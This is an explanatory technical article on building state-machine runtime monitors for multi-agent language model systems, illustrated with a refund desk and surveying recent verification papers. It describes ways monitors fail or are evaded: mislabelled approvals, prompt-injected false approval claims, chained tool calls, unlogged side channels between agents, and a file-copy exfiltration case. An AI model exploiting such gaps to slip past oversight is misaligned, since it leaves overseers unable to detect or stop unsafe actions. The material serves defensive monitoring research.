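# State-machine models for monitoring multi-agent language model systems at run time

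## What state machines and runtime monitors are

A runtime monitor is a program that reads the events of a running system as they occur and reports whether the system meets a stated requirement. A state machine consists of a finite set of states and rules for how events move it from one state to another. A turnstile, for example, is either locked or unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push locks it again. Many monitors are themselves state machines, and a state machine is also a convenient way to describe the system being monitored.

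Runtime verification is the discipline that builds and studies monitors. Its research community grew out of a workshop that began in 2001. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues report in *Introduction to Runtime Verification* that it is widely used in academia and industry, both before deployment, for testing and debugging, and afterwards, to keep systems safe and secure. More recent papers apply it to systems built from language models.

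Here, a multi-agent system is a group of language model agents that exchange messages, call tools (programs that act outside the conversation, for instance by moving money) and may share memory. The older research field of the same name defines the term more strictly. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark*, a 2025 position paper by Michael Luck, Michael Wooldridge and others, argues that many language model systems lack autonomy, social interaction and structured environments. This criticism applies to the example below, which is more like an assembly line than a society, but it matters little for monitoring because a monitor needs only a record of what the agents do.

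### The refund desk

Suppose an online shop runs a refund desk with three agents. The intake agent reads the customer's message and passes the case on. Its states are idle, reading and sent. The checking agent compares the case with the shop's refund rules, and its states are idle, checking, approved and refused. The paying agent's states are idle, paying and paid.

Seven kinds of event occur at the desk: *request* (a customer asks for a refund), *check* (the checking agent takes up the case), *approve* and *refuse* (its two possible decisions), *log* (an agent writes a note in the case file), *pay* (the paying agent sends the money) and *close* (the desk ends the case). The shop has three objectives, meaning things it requires of the desk in ordinary language:

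1. The desk makes no payment on a request before the checking agent has approved that request.
2. The desk closes every request within 20 events.
3. A request whose approval has an uncertainty score above 0.3 goes to a person before any payment. (An uncertainty score is a number that estimates how unreliable an agent's output is.)

None of the seven events records a handover to a person, so no program can check objective 3 until the desk logs handovers too, perhaps as a special kind of entry.

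### Events and traces

An event is one recorded step, such as a message, a tool call or a handover. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, a Python package for monitoring language model agents. The paper defines an event as a record with five parts: an identifier, source, kind, timestamp and data. At the refund desk, one event might be number 17, from the paying agent, of kind *pay*, at 14:02, with the data "request A, 40 euros".

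A trace is the sequence of events from one run. Ferrando requires a trace to be finite and to contain no identifier twice, and orders its events by when they reach the monitor rather than by their timestamps. This leaves aside the problem of agents on different computers whose clocks disagree.

Here are two traces of a single refund:

- request, check, approve, pay, log, close
- request, check, pay, approve, log, close

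Both traces contain the same six events, and the customer ends up with the same amount of money. But the trace in which *pay* comes before *approve* violates objective 1. Checking only the outcome would miss this, and so would a filter that judged each event separately, because every event is acceptable on its own. *AgentLTL* (2026) illustrates the problem with checking only outcomes by comparing two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. The runs have identical prompts and final answers but different traces. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), which covers agents that support military staff work, explains that event-by-event guardrails fail against attacks that string several tool calls together because each call is acceptable on its own.

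### The checking agent as a state machine

The following table describes the checking agent while it handles one request at a time. Each cell gives the next state, and a dash means the machine has no rule for that event in that state. The events *request*, *log* and *pay* do not change the agent's state.

| Current state | check | approve | refuse | close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| idle | checking | – | – | – |
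| checking | – | approved | refused | – |
| approved | – | – | – | idle |
| refused | – | – | – | idle |

The dash under *approve* in the idle row means that the designers expect no approval at that point, but the model may produce one anyway. In a conventional program, the code can make it impossible to approve a request that nobody has checked, but a language model has no such code inside it. The table leaves out nearly everything about the case, including the customer's letter, the amount and the agent's reasons.

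### The monitor as a state machine

A monitor can have the same form, but its states keep track of a requirement instead of an agent's activity. Ferrando defines a monitor as a tuple

M = ⟨Q, q₀, Σ, V, δ, λ⟩

where Q is the set of the monitor's states, q₀ its starting state, Σ the set of observations it accepts and V the set of verdicts it can give. The transition function δ takes a state and an observation and returns the next state. The verdict function λ takes a state and returns a verdict, or the symbol ⊥ where there is none. When an observation σ arrives in state q, the monitor moves to q′ = δ(q, σ) and returns λ(q′). If Q is finite, the monitor is a state machine.

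For objective 1 and a single request, three states are enough: *waiting*, *cleared* and *broken*. The monitor starts in *waiting*, with the verdict "undecided". An *approve* event takes it to *cleared*, with the verdict "holds", since no later payment on that request can come too early. A *pay* event that arrives during *waiting* takes it to *broken*, with the verdict "violated". It never leaves *cleared* or *broken*. On the faulty trace, the agent's machine and the monitor run side by side like this:

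| Event | Checking agent's state | Verdict on objective 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| request | idle | undecided |
| check | checking | undecided |
| pay | checking | violated |
| approve | approved | violated |
| log | approved | violated |
| close | idle | violated |

When several requests are open at once, the desk needs a separate copy of this monitor for each. Otherwise, an approval of request A would clear a payment on request B. Ferrando produced this error on purpose in a test where an agent obtained approval for one incident and then tried to send a report about another. The monitor stopped the report only when the incident identifiers were in place.

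When a rule is complicated, engineers usually write it in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, and have a program generate the monitor from it. They rarely draw the state machine by hand.

### Testing, model checking and runtime verification

*Runtime Verification and Testing*, a University of Lübeck course description, defines testing as the examination of a subset of a program's behaviours. The shop's engineers might write 200 refund requests, some of them dishonest, and check what the desk does with each. They cannot test every possibility, because seven kinds of event allow 7²⁰ different sequences of 20 events, or about 80 quadrillion. Most of those sequences make no sense as refunds, but the sensible ones are still far too many to test, and each can come with any wording a customer chooses.

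Leucker's *On combinations of static and dynamic analysis* defines model checking as deciding whether all runs of a system satisfy a specification. For the refund desk, the model would be the three agents' transition tables, and the model checker would search every combination of states that the tables allow. One request gives at most 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 combinations of agent states, before counting pending messages and shared memory, and the number grows exponentially as agents and requests are added. The search finds any path that leads to a payment before approval. If it finds none, the engineers have a proof that the tables allow no such path.

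Runtime verification examines the trace of the current run so far, which Leucker describes as a finite prefix of the system's actual run. The monitor at the refund desk updates one state as each event arrives, so it doesn't have to check the quadrillions of other sequences, or even the 36 combinations.

Runtime monitoring can be useful even for ordinary software that has been proved correct. Leucker points out in an article on safety-critical systems that a verified program may still behave incorrectly when it runs, because of a compiler bug or because the real environment differs from the expected one.

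### What changes when a component is a language model

With a language model, a transition table captures much less of the system's actual behaviour. Suppose a customer writes, "Your colleague has already approved this refund," and the paying agent accepts the claim and pays. No transition table contains that step, and no engineer could list every sentence that might cause it. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) argues that formal verification before deployment is impractical because language models are stochastic, their makers keep updating them, and their internal reasoning is opaque. A monitor avoids this difficulty by treating the model as a closed box. It only needs to detect a payment made without approval, whatever sentence caused it.

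Model updates are another practical reason to use a fixed rule rather than rely on a checking agent. When a supplier replaces the model behind the agent, last month's test results describe a model no longer in use, but the rule about payments and approvals stays the same. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* starts from this situation, in which military staff buy their models as components, receive new versions on the vendor's schedule, and cannot retrain them to fix problems.

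The main drawback of runtime monitoring is its limited coverage. A month without violations shows only that the desk kept the rule for the requests that came in that month. A model checker's proof, where one is possible, also covers requests that nobody has sent yet. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, therefore treats runtime verification as a complement to static verification, not a replacement for it, in pipelines that contain a language model. It considers static verification of such pipelines as a whole impractical at present.

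A finite trace is also not enough to check every requirement. If the shop had required only that the desk *eventually* close every request, no monitor could ever report a violation, because the desk might still close the request later. The limit of 20 events in objective 2 lets a monitor detect a violation.

A monitor that reads a record of a completed payment reports the violation after the money has gone. To prevent the payment, the system must hold it until the monitor returns a verdict. Ferrando stresses that being able to observe a step does not mean being able to stop it.

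A monitor also cannot check anything that the events leave out. If the checking agent misreads a receipt and approves a fraudulent claim, the monitor for objective 1 correctly reports "holds", because an approval did come before the payment. The monitor has no information about whether the approval was sound. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which evaluates monitors on recorded attacks from existing security benchmarks, concludes that the contents of the recorded trace matter as much to a monitor's value as the expressive power of the language in which engineers write the rules.

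A small experiment by Ferrando supports the same conclusion. A script made 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe. One monitor tracked the order of approvals and safety copies, and another checked the text and destination of outgoing reports. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through. Together they stopped all six and blocked none of the 28 safe ones. These counts are evidence that the two monitors complement each other, but they cannot be used to estimate how often real agents would get past them, because Ferrando built the cases himself and no language model took part.

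### Earlier monitors for software agents

Researchers monitored groups of software agents before those agents were language models. *RV4JaCa* (Engelmann, Ferrando and colleagues, 2022) added a monitor to JaCaMo, a framework in which programmers write agents with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A "sniffer" copies every message between agents, and another component converts the copy to a standard format and sends it to an external monitor. If the monitor reports a violation, a special agent warns the agents concerned, so their own code does not need to do any checking. The test case was a hospital system in which a human operator discusses bed allocation through a chatbot. Under one property, the operator could not change the subject between receiving the validation of a proposed allocation and deciding how to act on it. The other required an agent to answer every question from another agent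 before any further message was sent. As written, that property counts an unrelated exchange between two other agents as a violation, which would be a nuisance in a busy system. The work is a proof of concept and does not measure how many errors the monitor catches or misses. JaCaMo messages also carry a label such as "question" or "assert", an advantage the refund desk lacks because language model agents may write to one another in free text.

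### A proposal to monitor uncertainty and human objectives

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want monitoring to cover more than the order of messages. They are concerned that errors spread when one agent states something false, the next takes it as input, and repetition makes it look better supported than it is. They call for monitoring at run time, records of where each piece of information came from, and a "moderator" that oversees the whole system with symbolic rules and formal verification and brings in people where needed. A revised version of the paper also proposes modelling the system's state transitions, much as automata theory does, to formally monitor uncertainty across the whole system and the system's agreement with human objectives and the constraints of the situation while it runs. At the refund desk, such a monitor would have to track both whether an approval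 preceded the payment and how doubtful that approval was, which combines objectives 1 and 3.

Both versions are position papers with no implementation. The passage on state transitions is one item in a list of recommendations. The authors do not specify what the states should be, where the transitions come from, or how to combine several agents' doubts into one figure.

The revised version does discuss the objection that formal verification scales badly to language models, because they have enormous numbers of parameters, behave stochastically and are hard to interpret. With several agents, whose interactions change over time, verifying the full system becomes impractical. The authors reply that more tractable methods exist, such as doubly-efficient debate, a protocol in which language model agents argue over an answer before a verifier with little computing power. The verifier inspects only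 a constant number of critical steps, and an honest debater can win with a modest amount of computation (polynomial in the size of the problem), even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computation.

This reply answers only part of the objection. Debate is a way to judge whether an answer is right. It supplies no states or transitions, so it lends little support to the proposal to model them. Runtime verification answers the objection more directly because it doesn't involve verifying the full system and doesn't require examining the parameters. The objection still applies to the model of the system. Someone has to choose a manageable number of states that still distinguish an approved payment from an unapproved one, and has to revise them when the agents begin to work together in a new way.

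## Decide what to observe and what counts as a state

Before writing any rules, engineers who build a monitor have to list the events it will receive and the states it will distinguish. The two lists depend on each other, because a monitor changes state only when an event arrives. If no recorded event marks when the paying agent starts work, the monitor cannot have a state that begins then.

### What a joint state could contain

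A joint state describes the whole system at one moment. For the refund desk, it could include:

- each agent's stage of work, such as *reading* or *approved*
- pending messages, for instance an approval that the checking agent has sent and the paying agent has not yet read
- shared memory, here the case file, where one false note can mislead every agent that reads it later
- permissions, such as whether the paying agent may send money at the moment, and how much
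- the text of the conversation, from the customer's letter to the agents' reasons
- the monitor's own position, which for objective 1 is *waiting*, *cleared* or *broken*

Most of these take only a few values, or an engineer can easily reduce them to a few, but the text can take far more. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a message of 100 tokens can take 50,000¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. If the conversation has no maximum length, the number of possible texts is infinite, and no finite state machine can have a separate state for each one.

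A length limit would make the number of states finite but wouldn't make the model useful. Customers rarely write identical letters, so the desk would almost never return to an earlier state. A rule about what may happen in a given state would then apply to only one letter.

### Mapping situations to states

An abstraction solves this by mapping many detailed situations to one state. Formally, it is a function

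α: C → S

where C is the set of detailed situations, text included, and S is a finite set of states. An abstraction keeps enough information for an objective if any two situations that share a state also receive the same verdict whatever events follow. For objective 1, an approved request for 40 euros and an approved request for 4,000 euros can share a state. An approved request and an unapproved one cannot, because a *pay* event is harmless after the first and a violation after the second.

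For a single request at the refund desk, a state with five parts is enough to cover objective 1 and to record the score that objective 3 needs. Three parts are the stages of the three agents. The fourth is the approval's uncertainty score, reduced to *none*, *low* (up to 0.3) or *high* (above 0.3), and the fifth is the monitor's position on objective 1. Objective 2 would also need a count of events. The table applies this abstraction to one run.

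| Event | Detailed situation | Intake | Checking | Paying | Score | Monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | No case is open | idle | idle | idle | none | waiting |
| request | A customer writes 180 words about a broken kettle and asks for 40 euros | reading | idle | idle | none | waiting |
| check | The checking agent opens the receipt and looks up the return period | sent | checking | idle | none | waiting |
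| approve | The checking agent gives its reasons in three sentences, with a score of 0.12 | sent | approved | paying | low | cleared |
| pay | The paying agent sends 40 euros to the customer's card | sent | approved | paid | low | cleared |
| log | The paying agent notes the transfer in the case file | sent | approved | paid | low | cleared |
| close | The desk informs the customer and ends the case | idle | idle | idle | low | cleared |

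The five parts allow at most 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324 combinations, and this run passes through only six of them.

Two entries in the table are conventions. No event marks the moment when the intake agent hands over the case, so the abstraction counts it as *sent* once the *check* event arrives. The abstraction also counts the paying agent as *paying* from the approval onwards, even if that agent has not yet read the message. If the message got lost, the table would look the same until the case timed out. An engineer who wants to detect lost messages needs another event, such as "message read", and another state.

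The joint state should include the monitor's position because the agents' stages don't preserve the order of events. The agents end at *sent*, *approved* and *paid* whether the events follow the correct order (request, check, approve, pay) or a faulty one (request, check, pay, approve). Only the monitor's position, in the last column, differs, with *cleared* for the correct run and *broken* for the faulty one.

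Here an engineer picks the states by hand. A program can also derive a state machine from recorded runs, and *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) likewise begins by abstracting an agent's execution into symbolic states.

### Errors that an abstraction introduces

Any abstraction discards information, and what it discards determines the kind of error that results. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) is a good example, although it checks an agent's plan before the agent acts and is not a monitor. The plan is a short Python program written by a language model. CaMeLoT turns it into a finite-state machine with one or more states for each step of the program, and a labelling function L: S → 2^AP gives each state the set of atomic propositions that are true there. An atomic proposition is a simple statement that is either true or false at a given moment, such as "the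 plan now sends a message" or "the recipient comes from a trusted source".

CaMeLoT leaves out the conditions that control loops and branches. After each pass through a loop, the model may either repeat it or exit, whatever the real program would do. This keeps the number of states finite however often the loop runs. The model is an over-approximation because it also includes executions that the real program could never perform. The checker may therefore reject a safe plan, but the abstraction doesn't hide a violation that depends on how often a loop runs.

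A model that leaves out facts a rule depends on can miss violations. CaMeLoT does not model concrete values or the lists of people allowed to read a piece of data, and Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore let through plans that it should block. CaMeL, the run-time system that CaMeLoT extends, still checks those facts during execution. On a benchmark of agent tasks, the two systems gave the same result on whether to block a plan in 59 of 75 cases.

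The refund desk could have the same problem. Suppose the shop adds a rule that a manager must confirm refunds above 500 euros. The 324-combination model doesn't distinguish these refunds from smaller ones, so the engineers would have to add that distinction to the abstraction before any monitor could check the rule.

### A state that includes knowledge and belief

A more ambitious proposal puts what the agents know and believe into the state. Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, respond to the criticism in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark* that language model systems lack an explicit account of social knowledge and of the rules of coordination. They define the state at time t as

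z_t = (G_t, Σ_t, Π_t, R_t, q_t)

The table explains the five parts and how far the paper's proofs cover each of them. The refund desk examples are additions.

| Part | Content | Refund desk example | Covered by the proofs? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G_t | Official record of the facts and of what each agent knows | The paying agent knows that request A has an approval | Yes, but only for calls between two agents |
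| Σ_t | Beliefs held with more or less confidence | The approval is probably sound | In part, as weights on possible histories |
| Π_t | Protocol and resources | Today's refund budget has 600 euros left | Only as a limit on which calls can occur; no budgets |
| R_t | Stored messages, rules and evidence, with their sources | The case file and the refund rules | No |
| q_t | Position of a monitor for a rule about the order of events | *waiting* | No |

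In each cycle, a language model reads the current task and retrieved evidence, then proposes an action in a fixed format. A program called the Guard checks the proposal against the official record and either permits or denies it. Only a permitted action changes the record. The Guard never relies on a summary written by a language model. This design is sensible for the refund desk too, because a customer's claim that "your colleague has already approved this" would not change G_t.

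The proofs concern a much simpler setting, known in logic as the gossip problem. Each agent starts with one secret, and when two agents call each other, both learn every secret either of them had. If a rule allows agent a to call agent b only while a does not know b's secret, the Guard permits their first call and denies a second one.

Each agent also assigns a positive weight to every history of calls compatible with its observations. The probability of a statement is the total weight of the compatible histories in which it is true, divided by the total weight of all compatible histories. An agent *knows* the statement if this probability is exactly 1. Suppose two histories are possible, with weights 9 and 1, and the statement is true only in the first. Its probability is 0.9, so the agent does not know it. Changing the weights to 99 and 1 raises the probability to 0.99, but the agent still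 does not know the statement. Nasiri and colleagues prove that changing the weights never changes a decision that the Guard bases on knowledge, as long as all weights stay positive.

The theorem therefore does not apply to objective 3, which depends on whether a score exceeds 0.3. The paper explicitly excludes rules with probability thresholds. It also gives no formal meaning to ordinary messages and announcements. Defining one would require a language for their content, rules about who can observe them, a policy for ambiguous or untrue statements, and exact rules for updating the state. These are the hardest parts of the problem at a desk where agents write to one another in free text.

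The proofs also do not supply a finite state machine, because they allow infinitely many histories of calls. An engineer would still have to map the histories to a finite set of states, for example by recording only who holds which secret. The paper is an extended abstract without experimental results, so it is mainly useful for now as a checklist of what a joint state might need.

### Turning text into propositions

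If a monitor is to use the content of messages, something has to decide which propositions each message makes true. This step is called grounding or labelling. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, define a labelling function

L: (I × O)⁺ → 2^P

where I is the set of possible inputs to a model, O the set of its possible outputs and P the set of propositions. The function takes the whole sequence of inputs and outputs so far and returns the propositions that are true now. It needs the sequence because a single message may not be enough. "Yes, go ahead" is an approval only if the previous message asked for one.

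The simplest labeller is a fixed rule. If the checking agent approves refunds through a tool, the rule reads the tool's name and the request number and sets "request A has an approval" to true. Rules take little compute and always give the same answer for the same input, but a rule that searches free text for the word "approved" will also match "not yet approved". A classifier, meaning a smaller model trained on labelled examples, can learn such differences if the shop has enough examples from its own desk. A language model needs no training for the task, because the engineers can ask it, "Does this message approve the refund?" It handles unfamiliar wording better, but its answers may vary, and a customer could write a letter to mislead it. Nikolaou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attackers can craft text to defeat language models acting as judges.

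According to the summary in *SoK*, TemporalGuard (Cohen and colleagues, *Temporal guardrails for LLM conversations*, 2026) treats a conversation as a trace, grounds the messages in atomic propositions and checks rules in past-time linear temporal logic. Rules in this logic refer only to the present and the past, which suits enforcement because the monitor can decide at the moment of a payment whether an approval came earlier. At the refund desk, the message "The receipt matches, so I approve the refund for request A" would become the proposition *approve*, and the transfer would become *pay*. The monitor would then use only these propositions, not the original wording, to check the rule "if *pay* is true now, *approve* was true at some earlier step".

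*SpecGuard* (2026) detects attempts to persuade a model, over several turns, to break its safety rules. Each of its propositions is about the user's message, the model's reply or the history of the dialogue. A history proposition might record that an aim from an earlier turn is still active. History propositions keep the formal rules simple, because the rules then need only the operators "eventually" and "next". But they also move some of the tracking of earlier turns from the state machine to the labeller, where mistakes are harder to find. When a rule matches, SpecGuard reports the turns and propositions responsible, so that a person can check the labels against the text.

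Alamdari and colleagues compared two ways of checking whether agents broke a rule. In their own method, a language model only labels each step, and a program then checks the order of the labels. In the other, a language model judges the full record. They used records of agents in three simulated environments, covering package delivery, cooking and simple science experiments. Even small models used as labellers matched or outperformed much larger models that judged the full record. In controlled tests, language models reasoned less accurately about order as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules and propositions grew.

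The result supports giving the two tasks to different components, but the simulations made labelling unusually easy to assess. A program could read the true propositions directly from the simulated world, and verdicts based on those perfect labels served as the correct answers. A refund desk has no equivalent way to establish whether an ambiguous message was an approval.

### How one wrong label produces a wrong verdict

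Suppose the checking agent approves refunds in free text, and it writes to the paying agent, "I would approve this once the receipt arrives." The labeller mistakes this for an approval. The monitor for objective 1 then gives these verdicts:

| Step | Correct label | Verdict with correct label | Actual label | Verdict reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer asks for a refund | request | undecided | request | undecided |
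| Checking agent takes up the case | check | undecided | check | undecided |
| "I would approve this once the receipt arrives." | none | undecided | approve | holds |
| Paying agent sends 40 euros | pay | violated | pay | holds |
| Desk ends the case | close | violated | close | holds |

The monitor follows its transition rules at every step, but its final verdict is wrong. Later labels cannot correct the mistake because the monitor never leaves *cleared*. Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor's final verdicts are correct if the labeller is perfect, meaning that it assigns every relevant proposition and no incorrect ones.

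The opposite mistake produces a false alarm. If the checking agent writes "Fine by me" and the labeller misses the approval, the monitor reports a violation when the money is sent. One of the algorithms by Alamdari and colleagues resets the monitor after a reported violation, so that one wrong label does not make the rest of the run count as a violation. This does not help with the run in the table, because the monitor never reports a violation there.

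Small error rates add up over a run. If a labeller is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong label in 20 events is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Not every wrong label changes a verdict, and a monitor can allow for uncertainty by assigning probabilities to several possible current states. But for the events that matter most, it is better to avoid interpreting text. Nasiri and colleagues require each proposed action to have a type, a list of participants and structured arguments, with natural language as an optional extra. If the refund desk accepted approvals only in such a format, the sentence about the receipt could not count as an approval.

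### Events from the framework and events from the operating system

Most monitors receive their events from the agent framework, the software that runs the agents and passes on their messages and tool calls. These events are easy to interpret because they already have names such as *approve* and *pay*. But the framework records only what its developers set it up to record. *Agent-Warden* (2026) tracks processes and files inside the operating system's kernel, because one high-level instruction can set off many operations that never appear in the application's own record. For example, if the paying agent can run scripts, the framework might record only "ran refund.py", even if the script contacted the bank.

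*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) uses operating-system events to control agents that type commands into a terminal. It runs each command in a temporary, isolated copy of the file system and holds back the command's network requests. As the command runs, Tether records its system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or send data. It then translates these calls into a sequence of abstract actions of 11 possible types, such as *read*, *copy* and *uploadNet*. If the policy permits all the actions, Tether keeps the file changes and forwards the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

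This translation is an abstraction of events, and Tether pairs it with a small abstract state:

S = ⟨T, P, σ⟩

T is the sensitivity of the information the agent has read so far, P is the agent's privilege level (user or administrator), and σ gives the sensitivity of each file or network address. Reading a file raises T to at least the file's level. Writing to a file raises the file's level to at least T. A copy of a file gets the original's level.

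In one example from the paper, an agent uploads a harmless report to a website, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because the copy has changed the report's entry in σ from *Public* to *Sensitive*.

System calls do not show exactly how data moves inside a program. If a script reads one file and later writes another, Tether assumes that information passed from the first to the second. This assumption is sometimes wrong, which causes some false alarms. Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on two benchmarks of coding agents, with 344 attack runs and 1,590 harmless ones. Among the runs they counted as within its scope, Tether blocked every attack and wrongly blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other.

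Tether's scope excludes runs that interact with systems it does not trace, such as databases and background programs, and attacks that break no rule about the flow of data. The perfect score shows that the rules work when the necessary events are available, but not how often they will be available in practice.

System calls alone would be a poor source of events for the refund desk. They could reveal an unexpected connection to the bank, but not that a message was an approval. The engineers would do better to take approvals from the framework and use system-level events to check that no payment bypasses it, although they would then have to match records from the two sources and put them in order.

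### The cost of logging

In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe a bank whose agents check new customers' identities and credit histories. They argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents would be impractical, and that the data is spread across companies that don't share it. They recommend recording selected events, monitoring high-risk uses more heavily and agreeing on a common format for traces, with privacy protections built in. They give no figures for the overhead of logging, but they do for a related kind of check. Anthropic reduced the additional computation for its safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more intensive one only on what the light check flagged.

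The article also mentions sampling, as when network engineers log one packet in a thousand. That works for estimating traffic, but not for a monitor that tracks the order of events. If the refund desk recorded each event independently with a probability of one in a thousand, 999 of every 1,000 recorded payments would appear without their approval, and the monitor would report nearly all of them as violations. The desk could instead sample whole requests and record every event in each one. The monitor's verdicts on those requests would be reliable, but it would not check the others.

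Recording less about each event would take fewer resources. To check objective 1, the monitor needs only the request number and the kind of event for each *approve* and *pay*. Objective 2 requires a count of all events but none of their content. Objective 3 adds one score per approval and a record of any handover to a person. The desk could therefore monitor every request while deleting customers' letters early, which would also protect customers' privacy. But if the labeller turned out to be faulty, nobody could relabel the old conversations.

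### Channels missing from the event list

A monitor cannot detect activity on a channel missing from its event list. If the refund agents can edit a customer's profile and the desk does not record those edits, one agent could leave a note there and another could act on it without any message appearing in the trace.

Engineers can look for such channels by listing every place where one agent can write and another can read. They don't have to interpret everything they find. Sistla and colleagues point out that Tether cannot follow data in detail through a database or background program, but it can detect and block attempts to reach one. The refund desk could similarly stop agents from using customer profiles as a channel by letting them read the profiles but not change them.

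## Obtain the state machine by design or from recorded runs

Once engineers have chosen events and states, they still need the transitions between those states. They can write these themselves, have a language model write them, or have a program derive them from recorded traces. The choice affects what engineers can learn by monitoring the system with the machine, because rules that the software enforces limit what the system can do next, whereas rules derived from traces only describe what it has done so far.

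### A designer writes the machine

*StateFlow* (2024), by Yiran Wu and colleagues, is an early example for language models. A person divides a task into states, assigns each state a sequence of actions for one sub-task, and defines the transitions. That person must understand the task well enough to build the model and write the prompts. *StateFlow* lists automating this work as future research.

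Some agent frameworks support such designs directly. In LangGraph, a developer writes a graph. Its nodes are pieces of code that may call a model or a tool, and its edges determine which node can run next. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) uses LangGraph to build a system for engineering simulations, such as computing the stress in a beam. One agent clarifies the task, another plans the simulation, and a third builds it step by step.

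For each step, the building agent starts in the state *generation*, where it writes the necessary commands, and then moves to *verification*. If a check fails, it goes to *refinement* and back to *verification*. If the checks pass, it starts the next step. To change state, the agent calls a tool with the name of the next state. The harness, the program that runs the agents, checks this name against a list of allowed transitions before it makes the change. The transitions have no probabilities. "Markov" in the system's name refers to how the harness rebuilds the agent's working text at most transitions, using a compact record of progress instead of the full history.

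At the refund desk, the paying agent would have to ask to enter *paying*, and the harness would allow it only if the refund request was in *approved*. A customer's false claim of an approval would not change the list of allowed transitions. Monitoring also becomes easier because the monitor can read the current state from the harness instead of inferring it from text.

The harness checks only the order of the states, not the quality of the work done in them. In MarkovSim, the agent itself judges whether a simulation step has passed its checks. Lei and colleagues ran six benchmark problems three times each, with another language model standing in for the human engineer, and 16 of the 18 runs came within 10% of the published answer. In one failed run, two steps used different units, and the error became apparent only when the simulation was nearly complete. In the other, a stress value had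 the wrong sign, which the reviewing model also missed. The state machine worked as designed in both failed runs. The experiment included no runs without the state machine, so it doesn't show how much the machine contributed to the 16 successes.

Enforcement also fails if an agent can act without changing state. All three MarkovSim agents can run shell commands, and a list of allowed transitions doesn't limit what a command does. The refund desk should therefore make the payment tool unavailable outside the *paying* state. MarkovSim restricts one tool this way, a documentation search that works only during *verification*.

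### A language model writes the machine

Zhang, Liu and Xiao (2025), in *MetaAgent*, gave the design work to a language model. It receives a general description of a type of task, such as software development, and the construction has three steps:

1. The designer model analyses the task and proposes as few agents as it considers necessary. It gives each one a name, a system prompt (standing instructions) and tools.
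2. The designer model writes the states and transitions. Each state has an instruction, an agent to carry it out, and a list of "listeners", the agents that will receive the result. The conditions for leaving a state are ordinary sentences.
3. A model called the adaptor compares every pair of states and merges two of them if their agents' roles are too similar. It then starts the comparison again and stops when it finds no more pairs to merge.

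When the system runs, the agent assigned to the current state passes its output to a condition verifier, a language model with the same system prompt as the agent plus the list of transition conditions. If the output meets a condition, the system enters the corresponding state, which may be an earlier one, and copies the output into the listeners' memory. If it meets none, the verifier gives the agent feedback and the system stays in its current state, which Zhang and colleagues call a null transition. The run ends when the system reaches a final state, or fails when it exceeds a maximum number of interactions.

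For the refund desk, the designer model might write, "Go to *paying* if the receipt supports the claim and the shop's rules allow the refund." The interaction limit would resemble objective 2, but it would only stop the agents, leaving the customer's request open.

Zhang and colleagues tested MetaAgent with GPT-4o. On five small software projects, including a Snake game and a weather app, its programs passed 17 of 20 checks, compared with 7 for MetaGPT, a multi-agent system designed by people. On five machine-learning tasks, it scored 0.83 on average, slightly below the 0.86 of a system that people had designed for such tasks. In the software projects, removing the ability to return to earlier states lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.35, and removing the merging of states lowered it to 0.65.

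These figures measure whether the agents completed their tasks. They don't show how often the verifier chose the right transition, which a monitor would depend on. The verifier uses the same model and system prompt as the agent it checks, so the two may well make the same mistakes.

Merging could also remove a transition that an objective depends on. If the adaptor classified the checking and paying agents as having similar roles, it would merge their states, and no transition would separate approval from payment. The engineers would have to exclude those states from merging, because the adaptor compares only the agents' roles and doesn't account for the shop's objectives.

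### A program learns the machine from traces

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, derive a machine from recorded runs without any description of the task. A fixed rule first turns each message into an event type, for example the name of the tool that the agent called. The algorithm then has three steps:

1. Build a prefix tree. Traces that start with the same events share a path until they differ, and every distinct beginning has its own state.
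2. Merge all states that the same type of event leads into. This leaves one state for each event type, plus a starting state.
3. Delete every transition that occurred only once in all the traces, unless it is the only way out of its state.

Step 2 produces a directly-follows machine, which allows event *b* to follow event *a* if *b* came directly after *a* in at least one trace. The construction comes from process mining, a field that reconstructs business processes from their logs.

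Suppose the refund desk has recorded the following two traces many times each, so that step 3 deletes nothing:

- request, check, approve, log, pay, close
- request, check, refuse, log, close

The prefix tree has ten states. The traces share a path up to *check* and then separate, so the tree contains two *log* states and two *close* states. Step 2 merges each pair, which leaves eight states:

| Last event | Possible next events |
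| --- | --- |
| (start) | request |
| request | check |
| check | approve, refuse |
| approve | log |
| refuse | log |
| log | pay, close |
| pay | close |
| close | none |

This machine also accepts the trace request, check, refuse, log, pay, close. Nobody has observed a payment after a refusal, and such a payment would violate objective 1. The machine allows it because the *log* state no longer records whether the checking agent approved or refused the request. For the same reason, the machine accepts traces in which the desk closes an approved request without paying.

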